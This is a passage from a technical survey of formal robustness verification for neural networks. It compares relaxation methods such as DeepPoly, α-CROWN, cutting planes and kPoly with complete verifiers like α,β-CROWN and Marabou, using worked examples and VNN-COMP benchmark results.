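| MNIST IBP_large_0.4 | CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 |
| CIFAR10 IBP_large_8_255 | CROWN-IBP | 0.031 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 |

CROWN-IBP verified no images on networks with standard training. The intervals it uses for hidden neurons widen at every layer, so the later ReLUs get very loose relaxations, and a single back-substitution from the output can't compensate for them. On two residual networks trained against PGD attacks, CROWN-IBP also verified none of 1,591 images, while GPUPoly verified 1,299.

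The last two networks in the table, by contrast, were trained with CROWN-IBP. Interval bounds already determine whether most of their neurons are active or inactive, so DeepPoly has almost nothing to improve. CROWN-IBP is the sensible choice for such networks because it is also faster, with a median time of 0.19 ms on the MNIST network against DeepPoly's 2.92 ms. It is faster on the 6×500 network too, at 0.13 ms against 9.06 ms, but this is no advantage because it verified no images there.

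### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

Tighter verifiers can start by keeping both of ReLU's lower lines, which form the triangle with the upper line. A linear program can then minimise the margin over all the triangles at once. This program is still a relaxation, but it is as tight as any that treats each ReLU separately and uses only the range of its input.

Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier and showed that it applies to DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly. Some verifiers instead work with the dual problem, which looks directly for the best provable lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU and many other activation functions, even the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem has exactly the same limit.

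They then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the linear programs exactly and see how far existing methods were from the limit. The largest provable ε was only slightly above what Wong and Kolter's much faster method had found, while the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times larger. Part of that gap could be real robustness that nobody has proved. Where an exact solver could determine the true answer, solving the linear programs also closed little of the gap to it, so the relaxation itself was responsible.

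α-CROWN is the best-known way to approach the limit without a solver. It starts from CROWN's bounds and adjusts the slope λ of each unstable neuron's lower line. In the earlier example, with x in [−1, 3] and output 2y − x, the line y ≥ λx implies that the output is at least (2λ − 1)x. DeepPoly's λ = 1 gives a bound of −1, reached at x = −1. Near λ = 1 the bound is 1 − 2λ, so following the gradient reduces λ. The bound rises to −0.6 at λ = 0.8 and to 0 at λ = 0.5, which is exact. Every λ between 0 and 1 is valid, so α-CROWN can stop after any round and still have a sound bound.

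If the hidden neurons' concrete bounds are fixed, the best slopes can only match the linear program. α-CROWN can also tune a separate set of slopes for each hidden neuron's bounds, which narrows the triangles. Each round of tuning needs another back-substitution and a gradient, so α-CROWN takes a multiple of DeepPoly's computation time, which grows with width in the same way. The method is still in use, for example in Le and colleagues' 2026 verifier for wireless image decoders.

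### Cutting planes: using the inputs of the weighted sum

The triangle relaxation depends only on the range of the weighted sum that enters the ReLU. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues get a tighter relaxation by also considering the individual neurons in that sum.

Let y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The sum ranges over [−2, 2], so the usual upper line is 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1. But two stronger inequalities also hold:

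y ≤ x₁ + 1 and y ≤ x₂ + 1.

The usual line is the average of the two inequalities. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, it allows y = 1, while the second inequality allows only the true value, y = 0.

The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a formula for all of them and showed that, together with the two lower lines, they give the tightest convex enclosure of the neuron over a box of inputs. They also showed how to find, in linear time, the inequality that a given point violates most. A verifier therefore never has to list them all. It can solve the problem, take the worst point, and add the inequality that this point violates, which is known as a cutting plane.

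FastC2V and OptC2V are two verifiers built on this idea. FastC2V begins with a DeepPoly back-substitution, then works forward from the worst input it found to compute the value the relaxation assigned to each neuron. Wherever a cutting plane rules that value out, FastC2V replaces the neuron's upper line with the cutting plane, and then back-substitutes again. OptC2V adds the cutting planes to the linear program in three rounds per neuron.

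In the twelve-variable network, DeepPoly's upper bound for x₇ = x₅ + x₆ is 3, reached at x₁ = 1 with any x₂. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the upper lines allow x₅ and x₆ to be 1.5 each, while the cutting planes x₅ ≤ x₂ + 1 and x₆ ≤ 1 − x₂ allow only 1 each. When FastC2V replaces the upper lines with these planes, x₂ cancels and the bound becomes 2, the true maximum. If the forward pass had started from x₂ = 1, FastC2V would have replaced only the upper line for x₆ at first, and a second round would have been necessary.

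### Relaxing several neurons together

The other way to overcome the limit is to relax a group of ReLUs jointly. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced kPoly, which combines joint relaxation with DeepPoly.

For a group of k neurons, kPoly first uses DeepPoly to bound their sums and differences. In the twelve-variable network, x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁ and x₃ − x₄ = 2x₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so x₃ and x₄ can't both be close to 2. kPoly then splits this set into 2ᵏ cases, according to which ReLUs are on. Within a case every ReLU is linear, so nothing is lost. Finally it computes the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the cases. In the example this adds the inequality

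x₅ + x₆ ≤ 0.5(x₃ + x₄) + 1.

Adding the two separate upper lines gives the same expression, but with + 2 at the end. The joint inequality gives x₇ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which removes exactly the error that DeepPoly makes.

We can now compare all these relaxations on this network, writing the margin as x₉ + 1 each time:

| Relaxation | Range of x₇ | Range of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | [1, 5] |
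| DeepZ and Fast-Lin | [−1, 3] | [0.25, 4] |
| CROWN | [−2, 3] | [−1, 4] |
| DeepPoly | [0, 3] | [1, 4] |
| Linear program with triangles | [0, 3] | [1, 4] |
| Cutting planes | [0, 2] | [1, 3] |
| Two ReLUs jointly | [0, 2] | [1, 3] |
| True range | [0, 2] | [1, 3] |

Intervals give a better lower bound than DeepZ here, because the interval lower bound on a ReLU output is never below 0. Tang's algorithm therefore keeps the better of the two bounds at every neuron.

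The 2ᵏ cases limit group size, and computing the hull is also exponential in k in the worst case. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues used groups of two or three neurons on fully connected networks and approximated groups of five on some convolutional ones. On a 9×200 network, the volume of the box around the outputs was 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. The reduction from separate triangles to groups of three is equivalent to making each of the ten output intervals about eight times narrower. Which neurons are grouped together seems to matter much less than grouping them at all. Of 100 images, kPoly verified 20 with separate triangles, 34 with random groups and 35 when it grouped the neurons with the largest triangles.

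PRIMA, a later verifier from the same line of research, approximates the convex hulls instead of computing them exactly, so it can handle many more groups and let them overlap.

### The results on 6×100 and 9×200

Two MNIST networks with standard training became a common test for these methods. Each verifier attempted the first 1,000 test images, of which the networks classified 960 and 950 correctly. The region has ε = 0.026 for 6×100 and ε = 0.015 for 9×200. These scores date from 2019 and 2020:

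| Verifier | 6×100 verified | 6×100 time | 9×200 verified | 9×200 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 s | 259 | 5.6 s |
| Linear program | 201 | 50.5 s | 307 | 2,825 s |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 s | 392 | 57 s |
| RefineZono | 312 | 310 s | 316 | 860 s |
| OptC2V | 429 | 137 s | 528 | 3,451 s |
| kPoly | 441 | 307 s | 506 | 464 s |
| No counterexample found | 842 | – | 911 | – |

RefineZono uses solvers to improve DeepZ's bounds. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues measured the times for RefineZono and kPoly on a faster ten-core machine, while Tjandraatmadja and colleagues measured the other times on a single thread, so comparisons between the two groups are rough. The last row counts the images on which 100 gradient attacks from random starting points all failed. This count is an upper limit on the number of images any sound verifier could prove robust, and the true number of robust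 images may be lower.

The linear program closes only 6% of the gap between DeepPoly and this upper limit on 6×100, and 7% on 9×200. OptC2V and kPoly close around 40% on both. These results agree with Salman and colleagues. Most of what DeepPoly misses on these networks comes from treating each ReLU separately, and only a little comes from the missing lower line.

The linear program also gains little for the time it takes. On 9×200 it verified 48 more images than DeepPoly but took 47 minutes per image, about 500 times as long. FastC2V verified 133 more than DeepPoly in under a minute. If a few extra seconds per image are available, improving the upper line helps much more than adding a second lower line.

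In the tests of back-substitution methods described earlier, the newer methods differed in speed, with PRIMA taking about three times as long as α-CROWN on the 6×100 network.

kPoly improves less on DeepPoly when the network was trained for robustness. On an MNIST ConvBig network trained with DiffAI, it raised the number of verified images from 711 to 736. On a CIFAR10 residual network trained with Wong and Kolter's method to be easy to verify, it raised the number from 243 to 245 out of 290, while the average time rose from 12 to 91 seconds.

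### Joint relaxations for a few chosen neurons

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) try to get most of the benefit of joint relaxations without computing them throughout the network. They compute joint bounds for just two or three neurons in a single layer and use DeepPoly for the rest. They choose these neurons with a score, adapted from branch and bound, that estimates how much each neuron's uncertainty affects the output.

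For d chosen neurons, the method considers 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations of signs, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The number doesn't depend on the network's size. To tighten a joint bound, the method computes it separately for each way of switching the chosen neurons on or off, and keeps the loosest result, since any of the cases might occur.

Shmuel and Katz illustrate this on a small network whose output is never negative. DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, so it narrowly fails to prove that the output is nonnegative. Adding eight joint bounds on two ReLUs narrows the range to [0.1, 26.1], which proves it. Adding joint bounds for the first hidden layer does not tighten the range further.

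For the main test they built the method into Marabou, a complete verifier that normally uses DeepPoly to compute its bounds. They replaced only the first round of bounds and gave each query a limit of almost four hours. For comparison, they also wrote a version that computes joint bounds for nearly all unstable neurons. The networks use several activation functions, including leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to 0. The table shows how many queries each version solved:

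| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Chosen neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5×100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8×100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14×28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The 8×100 network accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries. The "nearly all" version mostly ran out of time, but it solved every query on the softmax network, where the chosen neurons weren't always enough. Shmuel and Katz wrote this version themselves, and kPoly and PRIMA compute their joint bounds differently, so its poor total is weak evidence about either of them.

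The counts measure DeepPoly's usefulness inside a complete verifier more than the tightness of its bounds. Marabou may have solved a query by finding a counterexample, and it can still solve a query after the first bounds fail. None of the six networks uses only ordinary ReLUs, so the results can't be compared with those for 6×100 and 9×200.

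## Comparison and combination with complete verifiers

When DeepPoly's lower bound on a margin is not positive, the analysis ends without an answer. A complete verifier such as Marabou instead divides the query into cases with tighter bounds, and stops once it has proved the property in every case or found a counterexample.

### Splitting an unstable neuron

Take the earlier example with x in [−1, 3], y = ReLU(x) and the output 2y − x, which equals |x|. The true minimum is 0, but DeepPoly uses the lower line y ≥ x and gets −1. Splitting at x = 0 makes the neuron stable on both sides:

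- If −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, then y = 0 and the output is −x, which is at least 0.
- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, then y = x and the output is x, which is at least 0.

Every x falls into one of these cases, so the output is never negative. Neither case needs a relaxation, so the error disappears.

One split isn't always enough. In the twelve-variable network, x₇ is the sum of ReLU(x₃) and ReLU(x₄), where x₃ = x₁ + x₂, x₄ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs range over [−1, 1]. DeepPoly's upper bound is 3 and the true maximum is 2. Suppose we want to prove that x₇ stays below 2.5:

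| Sign of x₃ | Sign of x₄ | Upper bound on x₇ | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ ≤ 0 | Either | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1 | 2 |
| x₃ ≥ 0 | Either | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 |
| x₃ ≥ 0 | x₄ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| x₃ ≥ 0 | x₄ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

Splitting on x₃ settles the case x₃ ≤ 0 immediately. In the other case the bound stays at 3 because the upper line for x₄ is still too high, so the verifier has to split again. It ends up with three cases instead of the four possible sign combinations.

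### Why the worst case is exponential

U unstable neurons have up to 2ᵁ sign combinations, which is about a billion for 30 neurons and 10³⁰ for 100. A verifier usually checks far fewer, because many combinations can't occur for any input and it stops working on a case as soon as the bound is good enough. In the worst case, the number still grows exponentially with U.

A benchmark by Edoardo Manino, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the difficulty by turning random 3-SAT formulas into networks. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of short clauses. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 only if the formula is satisfied, and another is positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1. A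 counterexample must therefore encode values that satisfy the formula.

Four verifiers solved all 100 instances with about 100 seconds for each, even though the formulas have up to 100 variables and therefore up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Both random formulas and ordinary networks can be much easier than the worst cases.

Doubling the width multiplies DeepPoly's work by at most about eight. If the share of unstable neurons stays the same, doubling the width also doubles their number, U, which squares a complete verifier's worst-case number of cases, for example from a billion to a billion billion. Each case also takes longer to bound.

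Another benchmark, by Konstantin Kaulen, gives some idea of what happens in practice. Kaulen trained pairs of seven-layer convolutional networks for certified robustness, one of ordinary width and one wider, and ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network. These are the shares it could not decide within 1,000 seconds:

| Images | ε | Ordinary width | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
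| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Widening the network roughly doubled the undecided share in two of the pairs and left it unchanged in the third. This is far less growth than the squaring in the worst case. However, the wider networks were trained separately and may differ in robustness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

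### Three ways to organise the search

Complete verifiers differ in how they choose and explore the cases. Early ones used solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which determine whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*). For robustness, the constraints describe the input region, the network and the condition that a wrong class's output is at least as large as the correct class's. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is none for any wrong class, the network is robust.

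Reluplex, published in 2017, and its successor Marabou build on the simplex algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex lets a ReLU's input x and output y take values that don't match, such as x = −1 and y = 0.5. It then corrects one of them, for example by setting y to 0, and adjusts other variables until the linear constraints hold again. If the same ReLU needs correcting repeatedly, Reluplex splits it into the cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. Postponing the splits can avoid many of them.

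Mixed-integer programming, which MIPVerify uses, describes both cases in one optimisation problem. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y = x when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver then minimises the margin. It typically starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. If the solution has a fractional a, the solver splits the problem into one with a = 0 and one with a = 1.

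Branch and bound can also work on the network directly, using a faster bounding method than linear programming. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region and runs an attack to look for a counterexample. If neither settles the query, it splits a neuron or an input range in two, computes new bounds for both parts, and discards each part whose bound is positive. It then repeats this with the remaining parts.

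α,β-CROWN works this way on a GPU. It obtains its bounds from α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of the lower lines, and can add cutting planes to tighten them further. For some small networks it switches to mixed-integer programming, so the three approaches are not strict alternatives.

### What DeepPoly's bounds contribute

All these methods need bounds on the hidden neurons, which often come from DeepPoly or a closely related method. If DeepPoly shows that a neuron is stable, the verifier needs neither a case split nor a variable a for it, which halves the maximum number of cases.

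For the remaining neurons, tighter values of l and u improve the integer program. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper limits on y meet at a = (x − l)/(u − l), where

y = u(x − l)/(u − l).

DeepPoly's upper line lies further above ReLU when the bounds are loose. The looser bounds don't make the final answer wrong, but the solver has to split more often before it reaches it.

ERAN offers this combination in its RefinePoly mode. It runs DeepPoly first and, if the proof fails, tightens the bounds of individual neurons with linear and mixed-integer programs, optionally combined with joint relaxations of several ReLUs. ERAN can then pass the final query to a mixed-integer solver, which takes less time because it starts from the bounds already computed. If the solver times out, the result is still "unknown".

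Branch and bound can use a fast verifier like DeepPoly to bound the network's outputs in every case. After splitting a ReLU, the verifier replaces the ReLU's two bounding lines with y = 0 in one case and y = x in the other, then back-substitutes again. It can keep the hidden neurons' old concrete bounds, which remain valid, and back-substitute only the outputs to the inputs. Each case then takes work proportional to N² instead of N³, but the bounds are looser.

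Changing the lines that bound a ReLU does not use all the information in a split. Let x₃ = x₁ + x₂ with both inputs in [−1, 1], and let the output be 2·ReLU(x₃) − x₃. When x₃ ≥ 0, the output equals x₁ + x₂. Minimising this over the whole input square gives −2, because the square includes points where x₃ is negative, even though this case excludes them.

β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles splits, solves this by subtracting βx₃ from the output, with β ≥ 0. Since x₃ is non-negative in this case, the subtraction can only lower the expression, so a lower bound on the result is also one on the output. The expression becomes (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂). At β = 1 its minimum is 0, which is exact. The verifier looks for good values of β by gradient ascent, in the same way as it tunes the slopes.

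### Splitting the input instead

A verifier can also cut the input region into smaller regions and run DeepPoly on each, which gives tighter bounds. This works best when the network has few inputs, because halving the range of an input doubles the number of regions. Two inputs halved once each give four regions, and 784 pixels give 2⁷⁸⁴.

Rotating an image changes many pixels but depends on only one number, the angle. In the 2019 paper, Singh and colleagues used this to prove that an MNIST network recognises an image of the digit 3 at every angle between −45 and 65 degrees, even if each pixel first changes by up to 0.001.

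The proof has two stages. For a range of angles, interval arithmetic on the rotation formula gives a range for each pixel, and together these form a box. DeepPoly then checks the network on that box. The intervals are loose for a wide range of angles, so the method can divide the range into small pieces, compute a box for each, and give DeepPoly the smallest box containing them all. Singh and colleagues made four attempts:

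| Batches of angles | Pieces per batch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Failed |
| 1 | 10,000 | Failed |
| 220 | 1 | Failed |
| 220 | 300 | Proved |

The second attempt computed the pixel ranges very accurately but still put the full 110 degrees of rotation into one box, which also contains many images that aren't rotations of the digit. The third attempt ran DeepPoly separately on each half-degree batch, but interval arithmetic made the boxes too large. The proof needed both the accurate pixel ranges and the half-degree batches, and took about eight minutes. DeepPoly had to succeed on all 220 batches, because a gap of half a degree would leave the claim unproved.

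### Scepter's splitting tests

Splitting repeats the same analysis on the same network, so a faster implementation can examine more regions in the time available. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with Scepter and auto_LiRPA, using DeepPoly, the same splitting procedure and the same search settings for both.

Their main test had 80 properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. The properties concern Lyapunov stability. They require a certain quantity to keep falling as the drone moves, which shows that the drone settles into the intended state. The network has only six inputs. With a limit of 25 seconds per property, the Scepter version solved all 80, each within 19 seconds, while the auto_LiRPA version solved 12. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million regions per second, about five times as many as auto_LiRPA.

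A property also counts as solved if the verifier finds a counterexample. In the 2026 competition, which used the same 80 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 68 and refuted 12. Scepter also proved 68, and the auto_LiRPA version timed out on all of those 68. The 12 properties that the auto_LiRPA version solved must therefore be the false ones, so it proved none.

α,β-CROWN is built on auto_LiRPA and solved all 80 properties in the competition with a similar time limit and a less powerful GPU, so the result doesn't show that auto_LiRPA is too slow for these properties in general. However, α,β-CROWN uses more than plain DeepPoly and splitting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes an addition to it that cuts away parts of a region already ruled out and tightens the hidden neurons' bounds. On Lyapunov problems, this more than halved both the problem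 size and the run time. A better search can apparently make up for a slower DeepPoly, and vice versa.

The difference was smaller in the second test, which used 36 safety properties of nine control systems, with a limit of 100 seconds for each. Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA solved 32, including 18 counterexamples each. Scepter was 3.4 times faster on the properties that both solved, but extra speed increases the number solved only when a property would otherwise narrowly miss the time limit.

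### Comparing complete verifiers with each other

König and colleagues tested complete verifiers on 38 CIFAR and 41 MNIST networks, using about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. They left out incomplete methods, so the study doesn't measure how often DeepPoly alone would have been enough. They ran the verifiers largely with default settings, without tuning them for each network.

No verifier was best on all queries. The leading ones often solved different queries, so running several together could solve more than running only the one that solved the most. König and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2022 results of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. The verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other missed. Most of the verifiers supported only ReLU networks.

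They also point out that comparing CPU and GPU verifiers is difficult, because a CPU verifier can run one query on each core, while a GPU verifier generally uses the whole GPU for a single query. The verifier that finishes one query faster may therefore take longer to finish a thousand.

### DeepPoly's relatives in VNN-COMP

ERAN took part in the first editions of VNN-COMP, but programs built around branch and bound soon took the lead. α,β-CROWN had the highest score at VNN-COMP (2021) and also won the benchmark category named "eran". ERAN did not enter in 2025 or 2026, but other verifiers still use its approach to computing bounds. nnenum has added bounds similar to DeepPoly's, and Bright, which first entered in 2026, builds on DeepPoly and CROWN's successors.

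In 2026, the organisers gave a verifier 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and deducted 150 for each wrong answer. Verifiers earned no extra points for answering before the time limit. The benchmark's proposer set that limit for each instance, usually so that the whole benchmark took at most six hours. Entrants chose between equally priced cloud computers with and without a GPU. The rules were nearly the same in 2025, when α,β-CROWN came first out of seven verifiers.

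The 2026 organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now lie inside the allowed region, with no tolerance for rounding. If the outputs violate the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to reject another verifier's proof. This avoids treating a rounding difference between two programs as a refutation.

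α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, out of 13 entrants, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and combined bound propagation, zonotopes, integer programming and branch and bound.

The entrant most informative about DeepPoly is SuperSimple, which came ninth. Kaulen wrote it as a simple baseline. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if all three fail, without ever splitting a query into cases. Since CROWN's bounds on ReLU networks almost always match DeepPoly's, SuperSimple is close to a DeepPoly pass with some extra tuning.

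SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182, so a plain attack is enough for most false properties. The difference in proofs was much larger: 544 against 1,982. It also varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Average time limit | SuperSimple proved | α,β-CROWN proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | 100 s | 120 | 121 |
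| CORA, small images | 575,000–1.1 million | 30 s | 21 | 25 |
| Sheared digits | 342,000–855,000 | 300 s | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 116 s | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 161 | 418 |
| ReluSplitter | 13,000–625,000 | 180 s | 28 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 0 | 127 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 1,200 s | 0 | 18 |

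On the malware networks, α,β-CROWN's extra techniques let it prove only one more property than SuperSimple. On the much smaller safeNLP networks, which have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, SuperSimple proved fewer than half as many properties as α,β-CROWN. The number of parameters therefore doesn't determine whether a single pass is enough.

The ReluSplitter benchmark suggests that unstable neurons are the reason. It rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same function but have more unstable neurons. Properties that held before still hold, but they are harder to prove. SuperSimple completed 28 of the 96 proofs that α,β-CROWN found across the original and rewritten networks.

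The two zeros at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so it may have failed because it ran out of time rather than because its bounds were too loose. Scepter takes between 0.16 and 1.7 seconds for a full DeepPoly pass on similar CIFAR-100 networks, so time would not be the obstacle on a GPU. These timings don't show whether the bounds would be tight enough to prove anything.

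The 2026 results also support König and colleagues' finding that no verifier is best in every case. On a benchmark of vision transformers, which have a different architecture from the networks discussed so far, ACT proved all 200 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 123, although ACT finished tenth overall.

Complete verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers as incorrect, on the benchmark designed to expose unsound verifiers. SuperSimple had 14 incorrect answers, all on the 3-SAT networks. ERAN and GPUPoly's protection against rounding errors is therefore still useful, especially since α,β-CROWN relies on auto_LiRPA, which has none. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, protects its proofs against rounding errors when it runs on a CPU.

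### ResNet50 and VGG-16

A single DeepPoly pass can finish on the largest networks when a complete verifier does not. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the two networks that only Scepter could analyse with full DeepPoly. α,β-CROWN ran out of GPU memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. They report that Scepter certified both networks.

The task was to prove local robustness in the L∞ balls described earlier, with ε below 0.0001. A single DeepPoly pass has a good chance of succeeding on balls this small because relatively few neurons are unstable. With a larger ε, DeepPoly could finish its analysis without proving robustness.

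In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the same network it failed on in the Scepter test. It had an average of 20 minutes per property, compared with 1,000 seconds in the Scepter test, and a GPU with 24 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. The competition properties may have been easier, and α,β-CROWN's developers had chosen its settings for that benchmark. The failure in the Scepter test therefore probably reflects the particular region, configuration and time limit more than a general limit on network size.

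There is no such second result for ResNet50. Unlike a timeout, running out of memory can't be fixed by waiting longer. Scepter's method of processing neurons in groups could in principle supply the bounds inside a complete verifier, but on a network that takes three minutes per pass, the verifier would have time for very few splits.

### Choosing between them

A single DeepPoly pass is the better choice when there are many queries and most are easy, as is typical of networks trained for verification. Its run time is also fairly predictable because it never starts an open-ended search. For the same reason, it suits very large networks, provided the input region is small enough for the bounds to prove the property.

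A complete verifier makes more sense when a particular query matters and "unknown" is not an acceptable answer. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to avoid each other, are a good example. They have only 300 neurons and five inputs each. α,β-CROWN settled all 186 queries in less than two minutes each, while SuperSimple left 85 true properties unproved, which saving a minute per query would not justify.

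In most other cases, it makes sense to run an attack and DeepPoly first and send only the undecided queries to a complete verifier. The time this saves depends on the network. On the 6×100 network from the previous section, attacks found counterexamples for 118 of the 960 correctly classified images and DeepPoly proved 160 robust, which leaves 682 for the complete verifier. If each ran to a 100-second limit, they would take about 19 hours, compared with 11 minutes for the DeepPoly passes. On the malware networks, the same procedure would leave almost no queries for the complete verifier.
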